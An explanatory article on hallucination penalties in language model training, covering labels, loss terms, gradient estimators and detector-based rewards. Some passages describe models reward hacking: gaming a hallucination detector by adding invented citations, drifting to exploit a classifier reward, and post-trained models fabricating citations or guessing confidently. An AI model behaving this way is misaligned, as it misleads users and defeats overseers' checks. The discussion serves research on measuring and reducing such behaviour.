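# Hallucination penalties in language model training: loss terms, rewards, and learned prompting, retrieval and decoding

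## What is a hallucination penalty, and why does ordinary training lack one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Such models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state as true something that is false or that the given source does not support. A hallucination penalty is a term that developers add to the training objective to discourage this. The standard objective has no such term. It measures how well a model predicts its training text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

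### Labelling a false answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, replied that he completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and that its title was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is correct, but the year was 2001 and the title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

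A hallucination label is a judgement of 0 or 1, where 1 means hallucinated. A judge can attach it to a token, a claim or the whole response.

| Level | Labels for the dissertation answer |
|---|---|
| Token | 0 for "CMU"; 1 for "2002" and for the tokens of the invented title |
| Claim | university 0, year 1, title 1 |
| Response | 1 |

The same text thus has a hallucination rate of two claims out of three, or one answer out of one. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its denominator, which may be claims, attempted answers or all questions. Response labels take less work to collect, but the single 1 in the last row does not show that the university is correct and the title is invented. Token labels can be ambiguous, because the words "in Machine Learning" occur in both titles and an annotator could mark them either way.

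Annotators use different rules for such cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counted fabricated citations in the output of open-weight models, treating a real work with the wrong year as real and a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Under that rule, the wrong year alone would not have made ChatGPT's answer a hallucination, but a claim-by-claim judge would still mark the year as wrong (a label of 1).

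The label also depends on what the judge checks against. A closed-domain hallucination is content that the documents in the prompt do not support, and an open-domain hallucination is content that is false about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the source. The detail may well be true. It still gets a 1 in a task that allows only the source, while a judge of open-domain truth might give it a 0. A faithful summary of a mistaken document gets a 0 when checked against the document and a 1 when checked against the world.

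Much of the literature uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination instead. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source, as when a summary moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and extrinsic when it adds something the source doesn't mention, such as a rainforest in Paris. Both are closed-domain errors. Kalai and colleagues, however, use "extrinsic" for text that contradicts the training data or external reality, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

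To penalize closed-domain hallucinations, a judge can compare each sentence of the response with the prompt, which contains all the evidence it needs. For open-domain hallucinations, the judge needs outside evidence from a reference answer, a database or a search engine, and a rule for what to do when it finds none.

### What the training loss measures

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss is next-token cross-entropy:

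L_task(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The cross-entropy loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next in the text. Suppose a training page gives the year of a dissertation as 2001. If the model assigns "2001" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, whether the remaining 0.8 goes to "2002" or to "banana". At a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. Cross-entropy has no separate penalty for a plausible falsehood. It also scores the model only on existing text, so nobody checks answers the model writes during pretraining.

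Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning again uses a cross-entropy loss, now on responses that developers want the model to imitate. Imitating them can raise the hallucination rate when they state facts unfamiliar to the model. Developers then usually optimise a reward on answers that the model generates, often a score from a second model trained on human preferences. This reward could penalise false statements, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it often favours them, because annotators tend to prefer confident, fluent answers and the reward model learns that preference.

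### The penalised objective

The general remedy has a simple form:

total loss = task loss + λ × hallucination loss

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily hallucination counts relative to the main objective. Ideally the last term would be the probability that the model hallucinates. Gumaan defines an indicator H(M, x), equal to 1 if model M hallucinates on input x and 0 if it does not, and calls its average over all inputs the model's "hallucination risk". Because H jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful gradient, so training has to minimise a differentiable substitute for it, called a surrogate loss.

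An invented example shows what λ does. Version A of a model has a task loss of 2.00 and hallucinates in 30% of all its answers, while version B has a task loss of 2.05 and hallucinates in 10%. B's task loss is 0.05 higher and its hallucination rate is 0.20 lower, so B has the lower total whenever λ exceeds 0.25. At λ = 0 the objective is ordinary training. At a very large λ, the model with the lowest total is one that answers "I don't know" to everything, which makes no false statements but is useless, and the task loss is included to prevent this.

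The formula looks like other penalties in machine learning. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which keeps the weights small and often helps a model to generalise. The KL penalty is common in reinforcement learning on language models. Developers freeze a copy of the model as a reference and charge the trained model for drifting away from it:

KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

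The sum runs over possible responses y to a prompt x. It is meant to keep the text fluent and to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

A program can compute weight decay from the weights alone, and can estimate the KL penalty from the probabilities that two models assign to sampled text. Neither calculation uses the meaning of the text. If ChatGPT had written the correct "2001" instead of "2002", the sum of squared weights would not have reflected the improvement. The KL penalty could even discourage the correction, because moving probability to "2001" counts as drift if the frozen copy favours "2002".

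A hallucination loss needs a judge, and the judge's mistakes become part of the objective. In Naboulsi's study, a program extracted 40,840 citations from model output and looked them up in five scholarly and legal databases. It could neither confirm nor reject 35.4% of them, and it agreed with a human on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, so Naboulsi added a second judge, a language model with web search. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, so without a special rule for legal citations the program would have counted many real court opinions as fabrications. In a training loss, that error would have trained a model to avoid citing real cases.

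### Why errors arise and why they persist

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that cross-entropy leads to falsehoods even when every training document is true. Their proof turns the generation of text into a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Build the test from equal parts of real training text and errors picked at random, and ask of each item whether it is valid. Any language model can sit the test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then states

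err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_iiv is its failure rate on the is-it-valid test. The factor of 2 arises because an error that the model wrongly passes has a probability of at least 1/|E| when the model writes, but a weight of only half that in the test. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, and a birthday has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of generated text and the share of real text that lie above the threshold. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

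A model well pretrained with cross-entropy should have a small δ, because if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down would lower the loss. With a small δ, the model must err wherever nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from false ones. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the hallucination rate. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

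The second half of the argument is that evaluation after pretraining rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing a date with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so the habit of guessing persists. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is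 slightly above that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

None of this makes hallucination unavoidable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this alongside a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues (2024), who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They count any mismatch with a computable ground truth as a hallucination, so an abstention would seem to count as one too, which may be why the two results appear to conflict.

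The theorem implies that a model that errs less often than the floor for calibrated models must have a large δ. It has to depart from its training text and decline to answer where a typical document would give a date. Where facts are rare, the penalty therefore conflicts with the task loss, and reducing errors means accepting some rise in cross-entropy. The theorem gives no value for λ, and Kalai and colleagues trained no model with a penalty. They propose adding the penalty to the scoring of existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, so that a model can answer only when its confidence exceeds a known threshold. If they are right about selection, a penalty in the loss could also have little effect when developers still choose which model to release by its accuracy.

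### Tests from 2026

Kalai and colleagues tested the claim about scoring using four frontier models from 2025 and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a crude safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives accuracy and a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The questions included neither scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
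|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14% of all questions. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard for all four models. Without the safeguard, all four answered too often even when the researchers told them they would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points for each error. Their scores were negative, and they would have done better by always abstaining. Announcing a penalty in the prompt was not enough to make these models cautious, which is some reason to want one in training.

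Naboulsi tested whether post-training increases hallucination, using 900 questions and twelve checkpoints, from base models to finished assistants. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage. A request for citations raised the share from 34% to 74% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9% to under 1% in base models. These results fit the misplaced-incentives account but are weak evidence for it. Base models rarely cite anything, so part of the rise comes from post-trained models complying with requests for citations. Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the increase would concentrate on obscure works, and it did not. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used, which suggests that much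 of it comes from imitating the form of a well-sourced answer. Nobody varied the reward, so its causal role remains unproven.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. In its experiment, models read a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out, and were asked which scientist the text meant. Eight model configurations gave the wrong name on between 2.5% and 37.2% of the 2,925 questions, often despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. The paper attributes these errors to strong associations from pretraining that override the detail in the prompt. Its theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result, so the support comes mainly from the experiment. If this explanation is right,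 the argument about rare facts does not account for all hallucinations. A penalty based on a model's own uncertainty could miss such errors, but one based on a label for the answer would still catch them.

Some models, at least, can abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species and allowed the reply "NA". A third of all responses described the species anyway, with rates from 0.5% to 92% across models. The test set contained only invented names, though, so a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score.

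### Where a penalty can act

Most hallucination penalties change the model's weights through the loss or the reward. The same penalty can also be used to train or select the prompt. In Naboulsi's experiment, telling the model in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32%. *I-CALM* (2026) also encourages abstention without changing the base model. In a system that retrieves documents before it answers, the penalty can influence what the system searches for and which passages it passes on. It can also be used to adjust decoding, the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities, for instance by setting how much randomness to allow.

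## How can a yes-or-no hallucination label produce a gradient?

Developers train language models by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and an optimiser then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of smooth operations from the weights to the loss. Cross-entropy has one because the probability of a given token varies smoothly with the weights, but a hallucination label does not, because sampling the text and judging it both break the chain.

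Before an answer can be judged, the model has to write it by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a weight change lowers the probability of "2002" from 0.300 to 0.299, the drawn token usually stays the same but occasionally jumps to a different one. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) traces the difficulty to these jumps. The derivative of a drawn token exists almost everywhere, but because of the jumps, averaging it does not give the derivative of the average.

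The judge then returns 0 or 1. Even if the text could change gradually, the verdict would stay at 0 until it flipped to 1. Some judges, such as a human annotator or the citation databases in Naboulsi's study, have no derivative at all.

### The average label is smooth

Both breaks concern a single answer, and they disappear when one averages over all the answers the model might give. Write h(x, y) for the hallucination label of response y to prompt x. (Gumaan's H stood for this label, whereas here the capital letter stands for its average.) For one prompt, the expected penalty is

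H(θ) = E[h(x, y)] = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · h(x, y)

The weights θ appear only in the probabilities, which change smoothly with them. The labels are constants, since "2002" is the wrong year whatever the weights are. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses the same fact for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, whose expected value is the probability of a correct answer.

Differentiating gives ∇H = Σ_y h(x, y) ∇p_θ(y | x), a sum over more responses than any computer could list. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns it into an average over the model's own output:

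∇H = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) h(x, y) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = E[h(x, y) ∇log p_θ(y | x)]

The full sum can now be estimated from samples. The model writes several responses, a judge labels each one, and a program averages h ∇log p over them. This average is the score-function estimate of the gradient, and REINFORCE is the best-known algorithm that uses it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out that this method doesn't require backpropagation through the loss or the sample. The judge can therefore be a person, a search engine or a lookup program.

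In code, the developer minimises the surrogate loss (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x), treating the labels as fixed numbers. The value of this loss means little, but its gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇H. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which a complete response receives one reward. Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, a label of 1 pushes down the probability of every token. In ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation, it would push down the correct "CMU" along with the invented title. Over many samples this effect mostly cancels, because "CMU" also occurs in answers labelled 0, but in a small sample it adds noise.

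### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.5, answers wrongly with probability 0.3, and abstains with probability 0.2. Only the wrong answer has h = 1, so H = 0.3.

The model computes a raw score z for each response, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Differentiating its logarithm gives ∂log p_y/∂z_j = 1 − p_j when y is response j, and −p_j otherwise. Putting this into the formula for ∇H leaves

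∂H/∂z_j = p_j (h_j − H)

| Response | Probability | h | Gradient p(h − H) | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.560 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 1 | +0.21 | 0.235 |
| Abstains | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.205 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the wrong answer loses probability and the other two gain. The last column uses a step size of 1. (A real model has no separate logit for each whole response, and changing its weights for one answer also affects others.)

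The correct answer gains more probability than the abstention only because it started with more. Both have h = 0, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. If the correct answer had started at 0.02 and the abstention at 0.68, their gradients would have been −0.006 and −0.204, and the model would have learned to abstain. A second wrong answer that the judge failed to catch would also have h = 0, and it would gain probability just as a true answer does. The penalty can discourage wrong answers, but another part of the objective has to train the model to answer correctly rather than abstain.

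The formula also shows that confident errors are the hardest to remove. If the wrong answer has probability P and every other answer has h = 0, its gradient is P(1 − P), which is 0.21 at P = 0.3 but only 0.0099 at P = 0.99. Li and Ng prove the limiting case for rewards, where a model that gives one wrong answer with certainty receives a gradient of exactly zero, so training does not correct it. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 1, but a model that comes close will hardly ever sample the alternative it needs to learn from. The errors that Hu and colleagues attribute to strong associations from pretraining may be hard to remove for the same reason, if the model makes them with high confidence.

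### Baselines

The score-function gradient is correct on average but noisy. In the example, the single-sample estimate of the gradient on the wrong answer's logit is 0.7 if the model answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. This estimate has the correct mean of 0.21 and a variance of 0.103. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 233 samples for this one prompt.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the label reduces the noise without changing the mean:

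∇H = E[(h(x, y) − b) ∇log p_θ(y | x)]

Subtracting b does not change the expected gradient, because E[b ∇log p] = b Σ_y ∇p = b ∇(Σ_y p) = b ∇1 = 0. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. With b = 0.3, a wrong answer gives an estimate of 0.49 and either of the others gives 0.09. The mean is still 0.21, but the variance falls to 0.034, so about 76 samples are enough. Responses with a label of 0 now also contribute, because h − b is negative for them and the update makes them more likely.

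Jang and colleagues list several ways to choose b: a running average of past costs, a small network that predicts the cost from the input, and the mean cost of the other samples. If the mean also includes the response being scored, the gradient estimate for N samples is multiplied by 1 − 1/N but keeps its direction.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, tried a simple version on repetition, another fault that a program can count but not differentiate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a reward of one minus the share of repeated four-token sequences, and subtracted the batch's mean reward as a baseline. They alternated these updates with ordinary likelihood training and with a loss on repeated tokens. In the small model, repetition under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) was between 0.5% and 2.0% with the reward, depending on the setting,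 and 5.5% or 5.6% without it. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, hardly changed. A single reward for the whole sequence worked better than separate rewards for each token, and a more complex algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was unstable.

The result applies only partly to hallucination. A program can measure repetition without error, but a hallucination judge makes mistakes. Lagutin and colleagues also generated their training text greedily. The derivation above assumes random samples from the model, so their update was not the unbiased estimate.

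### When hallucinations are rare

Li and Ng show that the variance of a one-sample estimate with a 0-or-1 reward is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the rewarded outcome. They were considering rare correct answers, but the same algebra applies to rare hallucinations. The variance they call extremely high at small P is high only relative to the mean. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((1 − P)/P), or about 1.5 when 30% of answers are hallucinated and about 10 when 1% are.

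The difficulty is clearest in methods that draw a group of responses to each prompt and use the group's mean as the baseline, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose each group has eight answers and 1% of all answers contain a hallucination. The chance that a group contains no hallucination is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every label in such a group is 0, so the mean is 0 and every h − b is 0. The update is therefore zero, even though the model has written eight answers and a judge has checked them all.

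A group would need 69 responses to contain at least one hallucination half the time. A fixed baseline does not help much. With b = 0.01, a group with no hallucinations would produce a small update, but it would only make the model slightly more likely to repeat what it has just written. *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method keeps a non-zero training signal when all responses to a prompt score the same, but the paper describes this signal as a consistency correction that contains no reward information.

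Choosing prompts well is more promising. The 92% figure assumes that the model hallucinates at the same 1% rate on every prompt, which is unlikely. If it instead hallucinates on 30% of its answers to one prompt in thirty and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, and only about 3% of all groups give a signal. But 94% of groups from the difficult prompts do, so a developer who finds those prompts can train on them alone.

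Finer judgements also produce fewer ties. Li and Ng use a verifier to compare each sentence of the model's reasoning with evidence. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to the reward for the final answer. Li and Ng claim that this makes the gradient non-zero whenever the evidence supports or contradicts at least one sentence, but under their formula the update is still zero if every response in the group has the same total reward.

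*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) breaks ties between correct answers to reasoning problems by giving a bonus to responses whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient of an expert's solution. For hallucination, such a bonus would reward resemblance to a reference text rather than truth.

### Replacing the label with a detector's score

A detector is a model that estimates the probability d(x, y) that a response is hallucinated. Replacing the label h with d removes the jump from 0 to 1, so two responses that would both have been labelled 0 may score 0.02 and 0.30. This substitution would not bias the gradient if d were the true probability for every response, but in practice the detector's errors do bias it.

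The score doesn't make sampling differentiable, so the simplest approach keeps the score-function gradient and treats d as a number. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this for closed-domain hallucination. Their reward came from an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, and was higher for summaries that the source article supports. They warn that more consistent summaries may be less informative or copy more of the article.

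*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score wastes most of what a judge model computes, and aims to extract denser rewards from that computation. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a token-by-token detector could also supply denser rewards, though the paper's own detector was built to locate hallucinations, not to train a generator.

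A detector is a neural network, so it has a gradient that shows how its score would change if the text changed. This gives much more information than a single score per response. To use the gradient, a developer has to propagate it back through the sampling step.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

The Gumbel-max trick rewrites a random draw as a calculation with separate noise. For each possible token i, draw uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and pick the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ. This picks each token with exactly its probability pᵢ. The randomness now comes from outside the model, and the only operation without a useful derivative is picking the largest value. Jang and colleagues replace that operation with a softmax:

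ỹᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ)

Chris Maddison and colleagues independently introduced the same distribution in 2016. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a real choice. Take the probabilities from the worked example, treat each response as a single token, and let the noise be 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
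| ỹ at τ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| ỹ at τ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| ỹ at τ = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The Gumbel-max trick would pick the wrong answer here, while the relaxed version passes the detector a blend of the three tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. At τ = 1, the blend is 33% of the first embedding, 59% of the second and 9% of the third. The detector's gradient flows back through these proportions to the logits, and from there to the generator's weights. However, *SEQ^3* (2019) observes that such mixtures do not correspond to actual words. A detector trained on real text therefore had no such inputs in its training data.

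The straight-through version avoids this by giving the detector the real token on the forward pass and computing gradients on the backward pass as if the detector had received the blend. The detector therefore scores ordinary text, but the gradient does not match the calculation that produced the score.

Both versions are biased. According to *REBAR* (2017), the relaxation's bias vanishes as the temperature τ approaches zero, but its variance grows without limit, so a developer has to tune τ. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high τ and lowering it to a small value above zero. *VGAS* (2026) averages the straight-through gradient over many noise draws and notes that this removes variance but not bias. REBAR combines the relaxation with REINFORCE to get an unbiased estimate with lower variance. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) still describes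 existing estimators as trading bias against variance.

Experiments disagree on whether bias or variance matters more. Jang and colleagues trained a small network to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from its upper half, using two layers of 20 hidden variables with ten options each. The test loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through version and 73.1 with the score-function gradient. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) computed exact gradients on a problem small enough to allow it and compared the estimates with them. The Gumbel-softmax estimates varied much less than those from policy gradients, but their mean squared error was larger because they were biased. Neither experiment involved a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position.

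In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) extended the comparison to Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier trained on labelled reviews supplied the reward. Each method ran for 250 steps.

| Method | Test reward | Gradient spread | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 2 hours |
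| REINFORCE with running-average baseline | 0.617 | 0.050 | about 1 hour |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | about 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | about 1.5 hours |

The method gave the best result with the straight-through step, but its gradients exploded without it. However, the paper labels the third column a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, and REINFORCE had half the training time. The winning model also drifted much further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 against almost none for REINFORCE, and the reward on the test prompts comes from the same kind of classifier score that the training maximised. Some of the gain could therefore be reward hacking. The temperature only fell from 2.0 to about 1.82, so the experiment provides little evidence about low temperatures.

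Judging tone is also easier than detecting hallucination, because a classifier needs only the text. A hallucination detector also needs evidence, and it must use that evidence in a way that is differentiable with respect to the generated tokens, which rules out search engines, databases and human judges. The generator and detector must also share a vocabulary, because the blend at each position is a list of weights over tokens. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (2020) met this requirement by using the same pretrained model for both. Memory use is another problem, and Nel reduced it by keeping only the 256 most probable tokens at each position. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) used REINFORCE instead of the relaxation partly to save memory, since REINFORCE processes only the reviews it selects, while the relaxation has to process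 every review it might have selected.

Researchers have applied the relaxation to tasks close to factual consistency. *TED* (2020) used straight-through Gumbel-softmax to train a summariser to stay close in meaning to the article, and reported that the biased gradient worked well in practice. *Math Word Problem Generation with Mathematical Consistency and Problem Context Constraints* (2021) used Gumbel-softmax to train a model to write word problems that match a given equation, a form of closed-domain consistency with the equation as the source. Neither objective amounts to a hallucination label, since a summary, for example, can be close to an article in meaning and still give a wrong date.

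As a compromise, *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses the gradient of the detector's reward only to find edits to sampled responses, then trains on the accepted edited responses with a policy gradient. The reward is computed on real text, so the detector never has to score blends. However, the unbiased formula requires responses drawn from the model's own distribution, and the edited responses no longer are.

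### Training on fixed text

A developer can avoid sampling during training by collecting responses once, labelling them and training on the result. The loss then depends only on the probability the model gives to existing text, as cross-entropy does. For example, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) adds an unlikelihood loss of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Every labelled hallucination produces a gradient, however rare such errors are in the model's own output, and the labels can be reused over many training passes.

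The drawback is that the labelled text goes out of date as the model changes. If the collection labels "2002" as an error but the model now wrongly writes "1999", the loss keeps lowering the probability of "2002" and does not lower that of "1999". Welleck and colleagues point out a related problem: a token-level loss covers only contexts from the training text. They add a second loss on text the model itself generates.

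Preference losses such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) compare two responses to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. They too need only the model's log-probabilities, plus those of a frozen reference model. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) describes DPO as working from a fixed, pre-collected dataset. With yes-or-no labels, a pair is useful only if exactly one response is hallucinated. If 1% of all answers are hallucinated, only about 2% of random pairs qualify. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that both responses in a pair may be better than what the model currently writes, or both worse, and the loss will still raise the probability of one and lower that of the other.

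| Surrogate | What must be differentiable | Bias | Variance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with score-function gradient | The model's log-probability | Only the judge's errors | High, especially for rare errors | Writing and judging new responses throughout training |
| Detector score with score-function gradient | The model's log-probability | The detector's errors | Often lower than with labels | Running the detector on new responses |
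| Detector gradient through Gumbel-softmax or straight-through | The detector, the relaxed sampling step and the model | Errors of the detector and of the relaxation | Low at high temperature, rising as it falls | Memory, and a shared vocabulary |
| Loss on labelled text | The model's log-probability | Labelled text differs from current output | Low | Collecting labels, and renewing them as the model changes |
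| Preference loss | The log-probability of both responses | Learns a ranking, often from old text | Low | Finding pairs with different labels |

### When the detector stops being accurate

Anyone who trains against a detector minimises its average score D(θ) = E[d(x, y)] in place of the hallucination rate H(θ). The two differ by a simple amount:

H(θ) = D(θ) + E[h(x, y) − d(x, y)]

The last term is the average amount by which the detector underestimates hallucination on text the current model writes. Tests run before training measure this amount on older text. Training lowers D, but the loss does not prevent the last term from growing by as much.

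Consider an invented question to which the model seldom gives the right answer. The detector recognises plain falsehoods but trusts anything with a citation.

| Response | Probability | h | Detector score | Gradient of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false answer | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.072 |
| False answer with an invented citation | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.065 |
| True answer | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.008 |

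With a cut-off at 0.5, this detector classifies about 91% of the answers correctly at the start. The false answer with a citation still receives almost nine tenths of the upward push, because it is nine times as likely as the true one and scores nearly as well. If training ends with the model giving that answer 99% of the time, D will have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.10 while H stays at 0.99, and the detector will be wrong about nearly every answer. The same detector would do much less damage on a question where the true answer was already likely.

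Backpropagating through the detector probably increases the risk that the model learns to exploit the detector's weaknesses. With the score-function gradient, the model can learn to exploit only weaknesses that its sampled outputs happen to hit. The detector's own gradient points directly to the changes in the text that lower the detector's score fastest, whether or not they make the text truer.

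A KL penalty slows the drift by keeping the model's output close to the text on which developers tested the detector. Developers can also keep training the detector. *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning* (2023) trains its coherence scorer alongside the summariser so that the scorer adapts to new output. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a hallucination detector on text from an evolving generator, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. It leaves out the short reference answers in question-answering datasets because they look too different from what a model writes.

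Automatic labels for the new text introduce their own errors. *Hallucination Self-Play* assigns a label of 1 to everything its generator writes as a deliberate hallucination, and accepts some noise in the answers it treats as sound. To catch drift during training, developers need a judge that the model is not training against, such as people who check a random sample of current answers. If the detector's average score keeps falling but the hallucination rate in that sample does not, further training is only teaching the model to evade the detector.

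## Which loss terms can be added to supervised fine-tuning?

The cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training responses, including the false ones. A developer who has hallucination labels can lower the probability of the false tokens or leave them out of the loss. Without labels, a developer can add a regulariser, a loss term that restricts how training changes the model, in a way meant to reduce hallucinations.

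### The unlikelihood loss

Suppose an annotator has given one token in a response a label of 1, and the model assigns that token a probability of p. The unlikelihood loss introduced by Welleck and colleagues is −log(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Its gradient on the token's logit is

∂/∂z [−log(1 − p)] = 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

The first factor is the derivative of the loss with respect to p, and the second is the derivative of the softmax. The two factors of 1 − p cancel. The gradient of the expected penalty with respect to the same logit is p(1 − p), which approaches zero when the model is confidently wrong. A third candidate is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary loss and minimises log p.

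| Loss on the false token | Gradient on its logit | p = 0.01 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.21 | 0.0099 |
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

At p = 0.99, unlikelihood pushes the logit down a hundred times as hard as the expected penalty. The unlikelihood gradient fades to zero as the error disappears. Gradient ascent hardly moves the logit at p = 0.99, but pushes at almost full strength once the error has nearly gone. Its loss, log p, has no minimum, so the weights keep changing, which can damage whatever else they store.

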